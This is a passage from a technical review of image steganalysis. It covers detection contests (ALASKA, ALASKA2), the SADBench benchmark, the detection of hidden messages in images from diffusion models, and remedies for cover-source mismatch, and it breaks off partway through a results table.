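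Because all the teams were affected, the drop can't have been a quirk of one detector. But a camera's own JPEG files differ from script-processed raw files in several ways, and the contest could not show which difference caused the drop. Some entrants responded by trying to add the test images to their training data. A warden who has already collected a large batch of a suspect's pictures could do the same, but this isn't possible when each picture must be judged as it arrives.

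Matched tests on BOSSbase don't face this problem because the collection is so uniform. The organisers of a later contest, ALASKA#2, point out on its website that BOSSbase images come from only eight cameras and are all uncompressed and processed in exactly the same way. *Toss that BOSSbase, Alice!* (2016) compares four embedding schemes on two other versions of the collection. It warns that designers who rely on a single source may over-optimise their schemes for it and make choices that work poorly on other images.

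### ALASKA

Cogranne, Giboulot and Bas designed the contest in *The ALASKA Steganalysis Challenge* (2019) around the constraints of a forensic examiner. Yousfi lists its conditions in *Modern Steganalysis*. The images were colour JPEGs with quality factors from 60 to 100 and sizes from 512 by 512 to 1024 by 1024 pixels. The organisers had resized, sharpened and denoised them with randomly chosen settings. They used four embedding schemes and adjusted the payload to the image size according to the square-root law.

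Entrants ranked the images from most to least suspicious. The official score was the share of stego images missed when the threshold allowed false alarms on 5% of covers.

The winning team, from Binghamton University, trained separate versions of SRNet for each JPEG quality factor, with 42,000 training images for each. In *Breaking ALASKA*, Yousfi, Butora and colleagues (2019) call colour separation their main trick. A JPEG file stores one brightness channel and two colour channels. At quality factor 95, a network that mixed all three in its first layer missed 48% of stego images at the 5% false-alarm rate. Adding networks that examined brightness and colour separately reduced the miss rate to 38%.

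The networks were trained on tiles of 256 by 256 pixels, so the team needed a way to handle larger images. It recorded the average, variance, minimum and maximum of each final feature map and passed them to a small second network. This also helped with the ranking, which had to combine scores from different detectors. Among images to which a deep network assigns a 90% probability of being stego, the actual share of stego images may be quite different, but the small network's probabilities were more accurate.

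For quality factors 99 and 100, the team found a clue that depends much less on the camera. Pixels are whole numbers before compression. At quality factor 100, every quantisation step is 1, so the encoder only rounds the coefficients. Decompression then gives values slightly off the original whole numbers, such as 141.8 instead of 142. These errors have a variance of about 1/12, and hiding a message increases it. If $s$ is the variance and $x$ is the distance from the nearest whole number, between −½ and ½, the density of $x$ is

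$$\nu(x;s)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi s}}\sum_{n}\exp\left(-\frac{(x+n)^2}{2s}\right)$$

where $n$ runs over all whole numbers. In a clean image, values very close to a whole number are about 2.3 times as common as values halfway between two. If Alice changes 1.7% of the coefficients by 1, $s$ rises to 0.1 and the ratio falls to about 1.8. At $s=0.2$ it is only 1.1.

An SRNet trained on these rounding errors had a total error of 1% at quality factor 100 and 6% at 99. It also worked on files from different JPEG compressors, probably because it relies on the arithmetic of rounding. The method doesn't work at much lower quality factors, because larger quantisation steps make the errors nearly uniform even in clean images.

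Before the contest ended, the team had built its own imitation of the test set. The table compares the results on it with the final scores:

| Entrant and test set | Missed at 5% false alarms | Total error | False alarms when half are missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binghamton, own imitation | 18.6% | 11.5% | 0.09% |
| Binghamton, contest | 25.2% | 14.5% | 0.71% |
| Shenzhen University, contest | 51.6% | 25.2% | 5.86% |

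Yousfi and colleagues link the gap between the first two rows to 400 test images that the organisers had compressed twice, which the team had not prepared for. The imitation may also have differed from the real test set in other ways, which could explain some of the gap. The total error rose by only 3 percentage points, while the false-alarm rate in the last column rose almost eightfold. A small group of unfamiliar covers with very high scores can cause such a rise while adding little to the total error.

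Even this contest used a far higher share of stego images than a warden would probably meet. The team's detector for quality factor 100 was accurate enough to confirm that only 10% of the test set were stego images. At that share, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 75 of every 100 stego images and 45 of the 900 accompanying covers, so most flagged images would carry a message. If only 100 images in a million carried messages, the same threshold would still find 75 of them but raise about 50,000 false alarms. *Cover-aware Steganalysis* describes a similar difficulty for an investigator who has thousands of images from a suspect's hard drive and no record of which ones a hiding program has altered.

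The winners considered the contest "wilder" than BOSS but still far from the real world. They thought heavy sharpening had made many of the images unrealistically noisy, and they listed unseen schemes, unseen processing and unusual quantisation tables as open problems.

### ALASKA2

The follow-up contest ran on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, in 2020, with $25,000 in prizes. Its full collection has 80,000 images from more than 40 cameras, including phones and tablets. The test set had 5,000 images. During the contest, entrants could see their score on 1,000 of them but not on the other 4,000.

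*ImageNet Pre-trained CNNs for JPEG Steganalysis*, by Yousfi, Butora and colleagues, describes a prize-winning contest entry that combined several ImageNet-pretrained networks with SRNet and two hand-designed feature sets. The combination scored 0.944 on the 1,000 public images and 0.932 on the hidden ones. The contest's scoring favours detectors with few false alarms, and guessing scores about 0.59. The two halves of the combination had scored 0.940 and 0.942 on the team's own test images.

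This drop of about 0.01 is small compared with those in the mismatch experiments, but it is weak evidence of robustness because the test images shared the training images' three quality factors, three embedding schemes and method of setting payloads. ALASKA2 mainly tested whether one detector could handle varied images after training on similarly varied ones. The same detector could still fail on images from a phone with its own processing software.

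The public score was also noisy. One EfficientNet did surprisingly badly on the 1,000 public images but was among the team's best single networks on the hidden ones. A team that chose its final entry by small differences in the public score could easily have picked the wrong one.

Contests also show how much a result can depend on the skill of the detector's builders. On the same ALASKA images, the winner missed half as many messages as the runner-up, and two other entrants missed about 54%. A controlled experiment with a single detector can't show how much better another team would have done. However, contest scores rarely show why a detector failed, because camera, processing, compression and embedding scheme all vary together.

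### SADBench

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that anyone can repeat, usually without hidden answers or competing teams. *Stego Battlefield* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SADBench, which covers eight detectors and twelve hiding methods. Seven of the methods hide a whole picture inside another picture, and five hide text. Most use trained neural networks to embed the message.

Hiding a colour picture in another of the same size takes 24 bits per pixel (bpp), 60 times the 0.4 bpp common in tests of S-UNIWARD, so the changes to the image are also large. A method called DS changes the colour values of ALASKA2 images by 4.5 levels on average, and DeepMIH, which changes them least of the seven methods, does so by 1.3. High accuracy in detecting these methods is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on schemes such as J-UNIWARD.

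The covers are photographs from a 7,200-image sample of ALASKA2 and from DIV2K, a smaller set of high-quality pictures. In matched tests on hidden pictures, two of the neural detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, had average F1 scores of about 0.996 on ALASKA2 and above 0.98 on DIV2K. They averaged about 0.97 on hidden text. SRM with an ensemble classifier averaged 0.80 on ALASKA2 and 0.68 on DIV2K for hidden pictures, and below 0.60 for hidden text.

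The F1 score combines the share of stego images that a detector finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. With equal numbers of covers and stego images, as in SADBench, it is

$$F_1=\frac{2(1-P_{MD})}{2-P_{MD}+P_{FA}}$$

| Behaviour of the detector | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Finds 99% of stego images, flags 1% of covers | 0.99 | 99% |
| Flags half of all images at random | 0.50 | 50% |
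| Flags every image | 0.67 | 50% |
| Flags no image | 0 | 50% |

An F1 score near zero is therefore different from guessing. A detector can only score that low if it misses almost every stego image.

This happened when Sun and colleagues trained detectors on ALASKA2 and tested them on DIV2K. For the DS method, the F1 scores were:

| Detector | Trained and tested on ALASKA2 | Trained on ALASKA2, tested on DIV2K |
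|---|---|---|
| XuNet | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Yedroudj-Net | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| YeNet | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| StegNet | 0.99 | 0.03 |

These detectors can have found at most 3% of the stego images in DIV2K, whatever their false-alarm rates. A warden using them would see few correct alarms and might conclude that hardly anyone was hiding messages. The F1 scores don't show whether a new threshold would help. The detectors may still have scored stego images higher than covers, with all the scores below the old threshold, or they may have lost the ability to rank stego images above covers.

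The change of collection may also have changed the embedding. For the matched tests, the researchers trained the hiding networks separately on each collection. If they reused those stego images in the transfer tests, both the hiding method and the covers differed between training and testing. Weaker embedding can't explain the DS result, because DS changed values more on DIV2K (6.4 levels on average) than on ALASKA2. It might partly explain the results for HiNet, another method of hiding pictures. Detectors trained on DIV2K, where HiNet changed values by 5.5 levels on average, did badly on ALASKA2, where the average was 3.4. StegNet's F1 score there was 0.24 and SiaStegNet's was 0.17.

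Most of the neural detectors transferred well for PRIS and CRoSS, remaining nearly perfect in both directions. Both methods make large changes, which may leave traces that differ less between collections.

Changing the hiding method had equally severe effects. After training on StegFormer images, StegNet scored 0.98 on them but 0.01 on both DS and CRoSS images. CRoSS makes the largest changes of all twelve methods, and StegNet detects it perfectly after training on it, so the detector missed a strong signal because it had been trained on a different one.

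SRNet's low scores in SADBench are poor evidence about its architecture, because the network probably never learned the task. Even in matched ALASKA2 tests, it was at chance level for DeepMIH, StegFormer and two of the text methods, with an AUC of 0.50 to 0.51. (AUC is the probability that a random stego image gets a higher score than a random cover.) The older XuNet had an AUC between 0.91 and 0.995 on the same four methods. But SRNet was the basis of the winning entry in ALASKA, where it had 42,000 training images per quality factor. In SADBench it had about 5,000 covers, well below the 15,000 pairs that Chaumont considers necessary, and none of the detectors trained for more than about half an hour.

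Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Interpretable Image Steganalysis for Invertible Image Hiding*, found similar failures with other training images. They trained six existing detectors on photographs of faces, with stego images from their own hiding network, and tested them on three general collections with other hiding methods. On DIV2K, all six detectors were exactly 50% accurate against both LiDiNet and StegFormer, which suggests they gave every image the same label. But StegNet was still 98% accurate against an older method by Weng and colleagues. Both the covers and the hiding methods had changed, so the test can't separate the two kinds of mismatch. The researchers were also introducing their own detector, which did better, and they trained the other six for only ten passes through the data.

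All the covers in SADBench are photographs, so its results apply only indirectly to AI-generated covers. The only partial exception is CRoSS, which uses a diffusion model to produce the stego image. A detector trained on CRoSS learns to separate ordinary photographs from generated images, and it could reach a perfect score by recognising the generator's output, whether or not an image contains hidden data. Testing for the hidden data would require covers from the same generator.

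## Experiments on images from AI generators

A generated image can look like a photograph but have very different noise, which is the part of an image that a steganalyzer examines. Hidden changes might therefore be easier or harder to find in generated images than in photographs, even for a detector trained on generated images. A detector trained on photographs might also misclassify generated images because it wasn't trained on their kind of noise.

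### How the noise differs from a camera's

In a camera, light reaches the sensor in random amounts and the electronics add noise, so the errors in different sensor pixels are nearly independent. Demosaicking then calculates each pixel's missing colours from neighbouring pixels, which spreads the noise in a regular way.

A latent diffusion model has neither step. Its decoder builds all the pixels from the much smaller latent. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it has to double the width three times, from 64 to 512. A simple way to double a row of 100, 104, 102 is to repeat each number:

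100, 100, 104, 104, 102, 102

The differences between neighbours are then 0, 4, 0, −2 and 0. Every second difference is zero, which wouldn't happen with independent sensor noise. The decoder's learned filters smooth the row and add fine detail after each doubling, but they can leave faint periodic traces. Training also tends to favour accurate brightness over accurate colour, so the colour channels may relate to each other differently than in a photograph.

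*A Single Simple Patch is All You Need for AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) distinguishes generated images from photographs by taking one plain patch from each picture, passing it through SRM's filters and training a classifier on the result. The method relies on photographs having camera noise even in plain areas, while generators concentrate on reproducing complex detail. If a generated sky is smoother than a photographed one, a change of 1 should stand out more in it, and generated covers should be easier to analyse.

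The difference also appears in the bits that hiding schemes change. In *LOTA*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) kept only the last three bits of each colour value, which leaves a number from 0 to 7. A network trained on small patches of these numbers was 98.9% accurate on average at separating photographs from the outputs of eight generators. Some of this accuracy may come from JPEG compression rather than from cameras, because the photographs came from ImageNet, which stores its pictures as JPEG files, and earlier compression also leaves traces in the low bits.

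Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting the Final Component of Generator Architectures for AI-Generated Image Detection*, isolated the effect of the decoder. They encoded and decoded ordinary photographs with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The content stayed the same and no diffusion took place, so any new trace had to come from the autoencoder. They trained a network to tell these copies from the originals, then tested it on 12 sets that each paired photographs with the output of a complete generator. It was at least 98.8% accurate on every set, even though some of the generators had a different kind of final component.

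The autoencoder also loses some of the detail in photographs. *AEROBLADE* (2024) reports that the autoencoder reconstructs generated images more accurately than photographs, presumably because a generated image has already passed through a decoder and has less detail that the latent can't represent.

In camera images, later processing steps tend to cause more mismatch than earlier ones. The decoder may influence a generator's noise just as strongly, in which case generators with similar decoders would produce similar covers. But a trace that distinguishes generated images from photographs does not necessarily determine how easily a steganalyzer can find a message.

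Generated noise also resembles camera noise in some ways. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) examined images from ChatGPT 5 and Adobe's Firefly Image 4. Darker areas had more noise, and the correlation between noise and brightness averaged about −0.5, about the same as in smartphone photographs. The generators probably learned this from the photographs in their training data.

Klier and Baier also averaged the noise of three images from each model at each resolution, which is how investigators usually make a camera's fingerprint. When an image is compared with a fingerprint, a score above 60 normally counts as a match. Other ChatGPT images of the same resolution as the fingerprint had a median score of about 549,000. An anomaly in the corner of the images accounted for some of that score, but the median was still about 85,000 when the researchers used only the central 512 by 512 pixels.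 ChatGPT images generated at a different resolution had a median score of 22. A user who requests a different picture shape may therefore create a new cover source without changing the model. The experiment had only 150 generated test images, so the large gap between the scores is more informative than their exact values.

Compression weakens these differences by removing fine detail. In *DeepFake Detection based on Noise Residuals*, Doi, Butora and colleagues (2025) took an SRNet already trained to detect J-UNIWARD messages in almost a million ImageNet pictures and trained it further to separate photographs from the output of nine generators. On seven generators not used in training, it was 89% accurate with uncompressed images, 84% at JPEG quality 90 and 77% at quality 40. A network built for steganalysis can evidently learn to recognise generated noise.

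*Protection Against Criminal use of Steganography*, a project summary from the French research funding agency ANR, describes the correlation between neighbouring pixels as a signature of how a camera makes a photograph. The researchers used this signature both to explain cover-source mismatch and to identify generated images. This fits the earlier experiments in which a small smoothing or sharpening filter was enough to make a detector fail. Those filters mix neighbouring values, as a decoder's filters do.

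### Early tests on generated covers

Researchers noticed cover-source mismatch in generated images before diffusion models became widely used. *Steganographic Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) used DCGAN, an early generator that turns random numbers into a picture in a single pass. The researchers trained a steganalyzer on about 160,000 generated images and tested it on images generated under other conditions. The steganalyzer did better when its training images came from several random seeds rather than one, so even the seed could affect how representative a training set was.

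As a control, the same paper tested an ordinary digit classifier, which was almost perfectly accurate both on real handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection, and on DCGAN's imitations. Generated images therefore don't confuse every kind of classifier. A digit classifier needs only the shape of the digit, whereas a steganalyzer relies on the fine noise around it. The paper concludes that artificial covers break the usual approaches to steganalysis, but small images from one old generator are weak evidence about current generators.

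Méreur, Mallet and Cogranne (2024), in *Are Deepfakes a Game Changer in Digital Images Steganography Leveraging the Cover-Source-Mismatch?*, asked whether Alice could use modern image generators to exploit cover-source mismatch. They tested a wide range of generators with current hiding schemes and detectors, and found that she can exploit the mismatch significantly by using generated covers, but that it can be mitigated. According to a later thesis that builds on this work, they used uncompressed greyscale images, and mismatch raised the total error to as much as 50%.

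An error near 50% could come from mismatch or from intrinsic difficulty. Distinguishing them requires a detector trained on images from the same generator as the test images.

### Four diffusion models and a camera-trained detector

The thesis is by Pristauz-Telsnigg, in *How synthetic images effects modern steganalysis*. It tests colour JPEG images from four diffusion models that run on an ordinary graphics card:

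- **Stable Diffusion 1.5**, the latent diffusion model described earlier.
- **Dreamshaper 8**, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that a user trained further for illustration and moderately realistic scenes.
- **PixArt-alpha**, which has a transformer as its denoising network but takes its autoencoder from Rombach and colleagues.
- **Playground v2**, whose design closely follows Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to version 1.5.

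Each model produced 10,000 images of 512 by 512 pixels. Pristauz-Telsnigg added 10,000 uncompressed photographs from ALASKA2, compressed all five sets at JPEG qualities 75, 90 and 95, and then embedded random messages in each compressed set at 0.4 bpnzAC, once with J-UNIWARD and once with J-MiPOD.

The detectors came from Aletheia, an open-source steganalysis program that includes a separate EfficientNet-B0 network for each hiding scheme, trained on ALASKA2 photographs. Pristauz-Telsnigg first used these networks unchanged, then trained them further on each generator's images, a step called fine-tuning. This produced eight new detectors, one for each combination of generator and scheme, each trained on images of all three qualities.

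Here are the total errors for J-UNIWARD at quality 75. The last column gives the range for the three detectors fine-tuned on other generators.

| Test images | Trained on photographs | Fine-tuned on the same generator | Fine-tuned on another generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamshaper | 11.1% | 2.3% | 4.1–6.3% |
| PixArt | 18.6% | 1.0% | 3.3–4.5% |
| Playground | 19.0% | 1.6% | 6.1–8.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 35.9% | 6.6% | 10.1–15.3% |
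| ALASKA2 photographs | 27.1% | not tested | not tested |

On Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, the camera-trained detector's error was 35.9%, compared with 6.6% after fine-tuning. Its regret, the extra error from training on the wrong source, was therefore about 29 percentage points.

This figure is probably too high, because the fine-tuned detectors seem to have been tested partly on their own training images. Each generator had 30,000 covers, 10,000 at each of three qualities. The command printed in the thesis sets aside 3,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing, which leaves 24,000 for training. But the reported errors come from all 10,000 images at each quality. If every run used the same split, about four in five test images had also been used for training.

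The last column avoids this problem, because the detector fine-tuned on Dreamshaper had not been trained on the Stable Diffusion images. Its error on them was 10.1%. A detector fine-tuned on Stable Diffusion should do at least as well on new Stable Diffusion images, so the true intrinsic difficulty is probably between 6.6% and 10.1%, and the regret between 26 and 29 points. Most of the fine-tuned detectors also quickly passed 90% accuracy on validation images not used for training, so memorisation can't explain most of the improvement.

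#### Are generated covers easier?

The thesis concludes that camera-trained detectors have serious shortcomings on generated images, mainly because of cover-source mismatch. The regrets support this, but comparing the results with those on photographs doesn't suggest that generated images are especially hard for the camera-trained detector. With J-UNIWARD at quality 75, its error was lower on images from three of the four generators than on the ALASKA2 photographs.

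Across both schemes and all three qualities, the camera-trained detector did better on a generator's images than on the photographs in 15 of 24 comparisons. The clearest exception was J-MiPOD at quality 75, where its error was 25.9% on the photographs and between 28.8% and 36.8% on the generated images. At quality 95 the detector was close to guessing on all images, including the photographs, where its error was 47% with both schemes.

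A detector trained on photographs can have a large regret on generated images and still do no worse on them than on photographs if messages are easier to detect in generated images. A detector with suitable training can then find most of the messages, while the one trained on photographs misses much of this advantage. One reason detection might be easier is that plain areas are smoother in generated images.

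Testing this properly would require a detector fine-tuned on photographs in the same way, which the thesis doesn't include. The nearest substitute is Lorch and Böhme's EfficientNet-B0, which misclassified about 9% of ALASKA2 photographs with the same scheme, payload and JPEG quality. Even detectors fine-tuned on a different generator had lower errors on Dreamshaper, PixArt and Playground images, but they had higher errors on Stable Diffusion 1.5 images. Images from three of the four generators therefore look easier to classify than photographs. However, the two studies differed in training and image processing, so a gap of a few percentage points isn't strong evidence.

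#### Other causes of the regret

Lorch and Böhme's result also suggests that Aletheia's detector was already affected by a mismatch on photographs, since its 27.1% error was three times theirs. Aletheia's documentation gives this detector an accuracy of 75.9% on ALASKA2 images, or an error of 24.1%, while the average error over the three qualities in the thesis was 38.9%. For J-MiPOD, the documented error was 16.3% and the average in the thesis was 37.6%.

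The payload is unlikely to be the reason, because Aletheia's networks trained on random payloads between 0.05 and 0.50, most of which are harder to detect than 0.4. JPEG compression is a more likely cause. Pristauz-Telsnigg started from the uncompressed photographs instead of the JPEG files that ALASKA2 provides, and compressed them with a new script to match the generated images. Fine-tuning then adapted the detectors to the script, the fixed payload and the generator together, so some of the 26 to 29 points may have nothing to do with AI generation.

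The results also may not carry over to the portraits and landscapes that users typically request. All four generators ran with an empty prompt, so the pictures show whatever the model produces without instructions. Their texture may differ from that of requested pictures, and texture has a large effect on how well a message is hidden.

#### The threshold problem

Every total error in the thesis uses the threshold that worked best on the test images. With 20,000 images in each test, choosing a single number this way makes the error only slightly too low. But a warden who doesn't know which images carry messages can't find that threshold, and judging by the average scores, the obvious choice of 0.5 would probably have worked very badly.

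At quality 95, the camera-trained J-UNIWARD detector gave Stable Diffusion stego images an average score of 0.936, on a scale from 0 (cover) to 1 (stego). The thesis treats high averages like this as a sign of good detection, but they mean little without the scores of the covers. These can be worked out approximately. If $P_E$ is the total error, the averages for stego images and covers can differ by at most

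$$1-2P_E=1-2\times0.4895=0.021.$$

The covers must therefore have averaged at least 0.915, which is possible only if at least 83% of them scored above 0.5. A warden using 0.5 as the threshold would have accused more than four in five innocent users. For ALASKA2 photographs at the same quality, the same calculation shows that at least 68% scored above 0.5.

Aletheia can warn users about such failures without labelled images. It hides a second message in each image, runs a second network on the result, and checks whether the two networks' predictions are consistent. A consistency value below about 0.7 suggests a mismatch. In tests on 400 stego images from each set, the only value above 0.7 was 0.745, for Dreamshaper with J-UNIWARD at quality 75, where the detector also had its lowest error. The values for the photographs were low as well, so the warning was useful but couldn't distinguish a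 mismatch caused by a generator from one caused by a different way of compressing photographs.

### Training on one generator and testing on another

A warden may know that an image is AI-generated without knowing which generator made it. The thesis tested each fine-tuned detector on the other three generators too. These are the average total errors over all four sets of generated images:

| Scheme and JPEG quality | Trained on photographs | Fine-tuned on another generator | Fine-tuned on the same generator |
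|---|---|---|---|
| J-UNIWARD, 75 | 21.1% | 7.1% | 2.9% |
| J-UNIWARD, 90 | 39.3% | 13.1% | 5.6% |
| J-UNIWARD, 95 | 47.3% | 18.5% | 9.9% |
| J-MiPOD, 75 | 31.9% | 4.8% | 1.9% |
| J-MiPOD, 90 | 37.6% | 9.3% | 2.7% |
| J-MiPOD, 95 | 44.8% | 17.5% | 6.5% |

The last column again includes training images, so the gap between the last two columns overstates the loss from using the wrong generator. The middle column doesn't have this problem. In all 72 combinations of test generator, different training generator, quality and scheme, the fine-tuned detector had a lower error than the camera-trained one. A warden analysing generated images would do better to train on some available generator than to rely on photographs.

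Part of this benefit comes from the shared script and payload, which all the fine-tuned detectors had seen. The generators are also fairly closely related. Dreamshaper is a modified Stable Diffusion 1.5, PixArt uses an autoencoder from the same research, and Playground follows a later Stable Diffusion model. The results are much less informative about generators with a different kind of final component, such as one that assembles a picture from a fixed vocabulary of patches.

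JPEG quality matters because it determines how much each hidden change alters the pixels. With the standard JPEG tables, quantisation steps are about five times as large at quality 75 as at quality 95, so changing a coefficient by one step leaves a much stronger pattern in the pixels. At quality 95 the pattern is weak, and detecting it requires a more precise model of the covers' noise. Some detectors then perform much worse on images from a generator other than the one they were fine-tuned on. With J-MiPOD, the detector fine-tuned on PixArt had an error of 33.5% on Stable Diffusion images at quality 95, compared with 8.1% at quality 75.

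Transfer was also better in some directions than others. At quality 95, the detector fine-tuned on Stable Diffusion 1.5 did better on Dreamshaper, PixArt and Playground images than any detector from another generator, with both hiding schemes. In the opposite direction, detectors from those three generators had errors of 28% to 33% on Stable Diffusion images. Training on the hardest source gave the most transferable detector, perhaps because it couldn't rely on clues that exist only in very smooth images. Similarly, in the camera experiments, a network trained on the nearly noise-free Nikon did badly on other cameras. But the network trained on the noisy Canon also did badly, so choosing the hardest source isn't a reliable rule.

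A close relationship between models didn't reliably indicate a lower detection error either. Dreamshaper is the closest relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but with J-MiPOD at quality 75, the detector trained on its images had an error of 8.8% on Stable Diffusion images, slightly higher than the detectors trained on images from PixArt (8.1%) and Playground (8.5%). Further training can change a model's noise, and one model's images can contain more texture than another's, so testing a detector is more reliable than choosing it by the model's name or origin.

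### The same problem in deepfake detection

Programs that separate generated images from photographs face a related mismatch. Mallet, Cogranne and colleagues (2025), in *How Much is the Source Mismatch an Important Problem for Deepfake Detection?*, compare it with the one in steganalysis. Both tasks involve finding a weak signal in a complex image, so a small change in the data can cause a large loss of accuracy. They argue that most studies treat each generator as a single source and ignore its settings. They study five text-to-image models, varying the settings of each. According to Pristauz-Telsnigg, this line of research finds dramatic losses of accuracy even when the generation settings change only slightly.

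Deepfake detection differs from steganalysis, however, because a deepfake detector can succeed by finding any trace that many generators share. This is why Liu and colleagues could reach an average accuracy of 98.8% on 22 test sets after training on only 300 photographs and 300 copies of photographs that had passed through three kinds of final component. In steganalysis, the covers and the stego images both contain that trace. The detector has to ignore it and find the much smaller effect of the message, so good results in deepfake detection don't imply that a steganalyzer will transfer equally well.

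Deepfake detectors and steganalyzers can also fail in different ways. When Liu and colleagues tested an earlier deepfake detector called B-Free on images from the generator Flux, it was only 69.6% accurate. Its average precision, which depends only on how well the scores rank the images, was still 93.6%, so a better threshold would probably have corrected many of the errors. The camera-trained steganalyzer had an error of 35.9% on Stable Diffusion images even with the best possible threshold, so it had partly lost the ability to rank stego images above covers.

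## Trials of remedies for source mismatch

A warden who knows exactly how Alice makes her covers can remove the mismatch by making more of them, hiding messages in copies and training a detector on both. Wardens rarely know the source that well, so researchers have tried three main remedies. The holistic approach trains one detector on many sources. The atomistic approach trains a detector for each source and uses a selector to choose between them. Domain adaptation uses unlabelled images from the suspect to make the training data more like them.

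### One detector for many sources

A detector trained on many kinds of noise should rely less on the peculiarities of any one of them. Giboulot and colleagues got good results by training EfficientNet on mixtures of sources, but their mixtures always included the test source. A warden needs a detector that also works on sources outside the training mixture.

In their 2022 study of 243 processing pipelines, Abecidan and colleagues chose the sources by set covering. They trained a detector on each pipeline and tested it on all the others. One source covers another if the detector trained on the first stays within a chosen limit on regret when tested on the second. They wanted a small group of sources that together cover all 243. Finding the smallest such group is computationally hard, so they used a greedy algorithm, which picks the source that covers the most others, removes everything it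 covers, and repeats.

Suppose source A covers itself, B, C and D, while E covers itself, D and F. The algorithm picks A first and then E, and these two sources cover all six. For the 243 pipelines it gave these results:

| Highest regret allowed | Sources chosen | Lower bound on the number needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 26 | 6 |
| 4 points | 14 | 3 |
| 6 points | 11 | 3 |
| 8 points | 10 | 2 |
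| 10 points | 5 | 1 |

With a limit of 10 points, just two of the five chosen sources covered 228 pipelines. One covered mostly heavily denoised images and the other mostly noisy ones.

The researchers then mixed the chosen sources and used them to fine-tune a neural network already trained for steganalysis. They left out any source that covered fewer than ten others, because these unusual sources harmed the training. The table gives the regrets in percentage points on two collections from outside the grid, with J-UNIWARD messages at 0.5 bpnzAC:

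| Training set | Number of covers | Regret on Flickr photographs | Regret on BOSSbase and BOWS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 243 pipelines | 64,000 | 18 | 6 |
| ALASKA | 64,000 | 19 | 5 |
| Covering, 2-point limit | 18,000 | 18 | 8 |
| Covering, 4-point limit | 18,000 | 15 | 9 |
| Covering, 6-point limit | 14,000 | 18 | 8 |
| Covering, 8-point limit | 11,000 | 10 | 13 |
| Covering, 10-point limit | 7,000 | 13 | 10 |

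The training set that did best on Flickr was about a sixth the size of the full grid. Random selections of the same number of pipelines had an average regret of 17 points there, so the choice of sources mattered. But the regrets don't fall steadily as the limit changes, and this set did worst on BOSSbase and BOWS2. A warden without labelled test images couldn't have known which set to use. Even the best set had an error of about 34% on Flickr, because those photographs had an intrinsic difficulty of 24%.

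### A specialised detector for each source

In an atomistic system, a selector identifies the source of an image, and a detector trained on that source then looks for a hidden message. Borghys, Bas and Bruyninckx (2018), in *Facing the Cover-Source Mismatch on JPHide using Training-Set Design*, trained a classifier to recognise the processing pipeline and built a training set to match. Hidden messages didn't disturb the recognition. The resulting detector beat one trained on a mixture of sources and performed almost as well as one trained on the correct source.

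In *Steganalysis with cover-source mismatch and a small learning database* (2014), Pasquet, Bringay and Chaumont proposed sorting a mixed collection into clusters of similar images, which they called islets, and training one detector per cluster. This method doesn't require knowing which source each image came from.

The selector can also use a whole batch of images from one suspect. In a 2023 study, Abecidan and colleagues chose each training source by the main directions in which its features vary, which were their best predictor of regret. When they had 500 unlabelled images from the suspect, at most 2% of targets had a regret above 5 points, compared with 8.7% for a classifier that assigned each image to one of eight representative sources.

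The geometric method needs enough images to estimate those directions. With 100 images, between 2.5% and 4.6% of targets had a regret above 5 points, depending on how many of the images carried messages. With 10 images, the share was between 24% and 45%.

The researchers also used the same measure to build a training source rather than pick a ready-made one. They processed raw photographs, measured how far their features were from the suspect's, and adjusted the processing to reduce the distance. They tried this on 30,000 pairs of sources with regrets above 20 points. Within 100 rounds, the regret fell to 5 points or less in 88% of cases. However, the targets came from the same grid of denoising, downsampling and sharpening settings, so the search could reproduce their pipelines, which may not be possible with a suspect's own software.

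An atomistic system can fail because its pool lacks the right source or because the selector picks the wrong one. In either case, the system uses a detector specialised for another source, and that detector can perform much worse than a general one.

### Adapting to the suspect's images

Domain adaptation uses labelled training images and an unlabelled batch of images from the suspect. Chaumont describes its aim as a representation that stays the same across sources. A simple version shifts the features of the suspect's images so that their average matches the training average.

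Suppose training covers have a feature value of 0 and stego images a value of 1, in equal numbers, so the average and the threshold are both 0.5. The suspect's covers have a value of 5 and the stego images a value of 6. If half of the batch carries messages, its average is 5.5. Subtracting 5 matches the averages and moves the covers to 0 and the stego images to 1. But if only 1% carries messages, the average is 5.01 and the method subtracts 4.51. Clean images then land at 0.49, just below the threshold, and ordinary variation would push nearly half of them over it.

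Matching can also swap the classes. If embedding lowers the feature in the suspect's source, covers might lie at 6 and stego images at 5. With equal numbers of each, subtracting 5 again matches the averages exactly, but the detector misclassifies every image.

Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2024), in *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis*, tested two established methods on five artificial pipelines and three Flickr users. CORAL transforms the training features so that they vary together as the suspect's do. Its accuracy was 50% on all eight targets, no better than guessing, probably because 500 images are too few to estimate how 8,000 DCTR features vary together. The other method, subspace alignment, rotates the main directions of the training features towards the suspect's. It raised the accuracy from 54% to 66% for the Sony user but lowered it from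 64% to 51% for the Nikon user. The researchers had even tuned it for the best accuracy on the target, which a warden without labels can't do.

Their own method, TADA, adapts the training images instead of the features. It learns a small filter that makes raw photographs from ALASKA resemble the suspect's images, then trains an ordinary detector on the filtered photographs. For a filter of 3 by 3 pixels, symmetry and a fixed total weight leave only two numbers to learn. In the 2026 version, Abecidan and colleagues adjust the filter to minimise

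$$L=\lambda\lVert C_S-C_T\rVert^2+\mu W+\gamma R$$

where $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the covariance matrices of the noise residuals in the training and target images, $W$ is the distance between the two distributions of residuals, and $R$ penalises unrealistic pictures. The weights $\lambda$, $\mu$ and $\gamma$ balance the three terms. Covariances work better here than correlations because two sources can have the same correlations but very different amounts of noise.

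On the artificial smoothing and sharpening filters that had caused regrets of 50 and 27 points, TADA reduced the regret to 2 points and 0. It did this even though every target image carried a message. The researchers then compared all three kinds of remedy on the Flickr users. These are the regrets in percentage points:

| Training images | Sony | Nikon | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|
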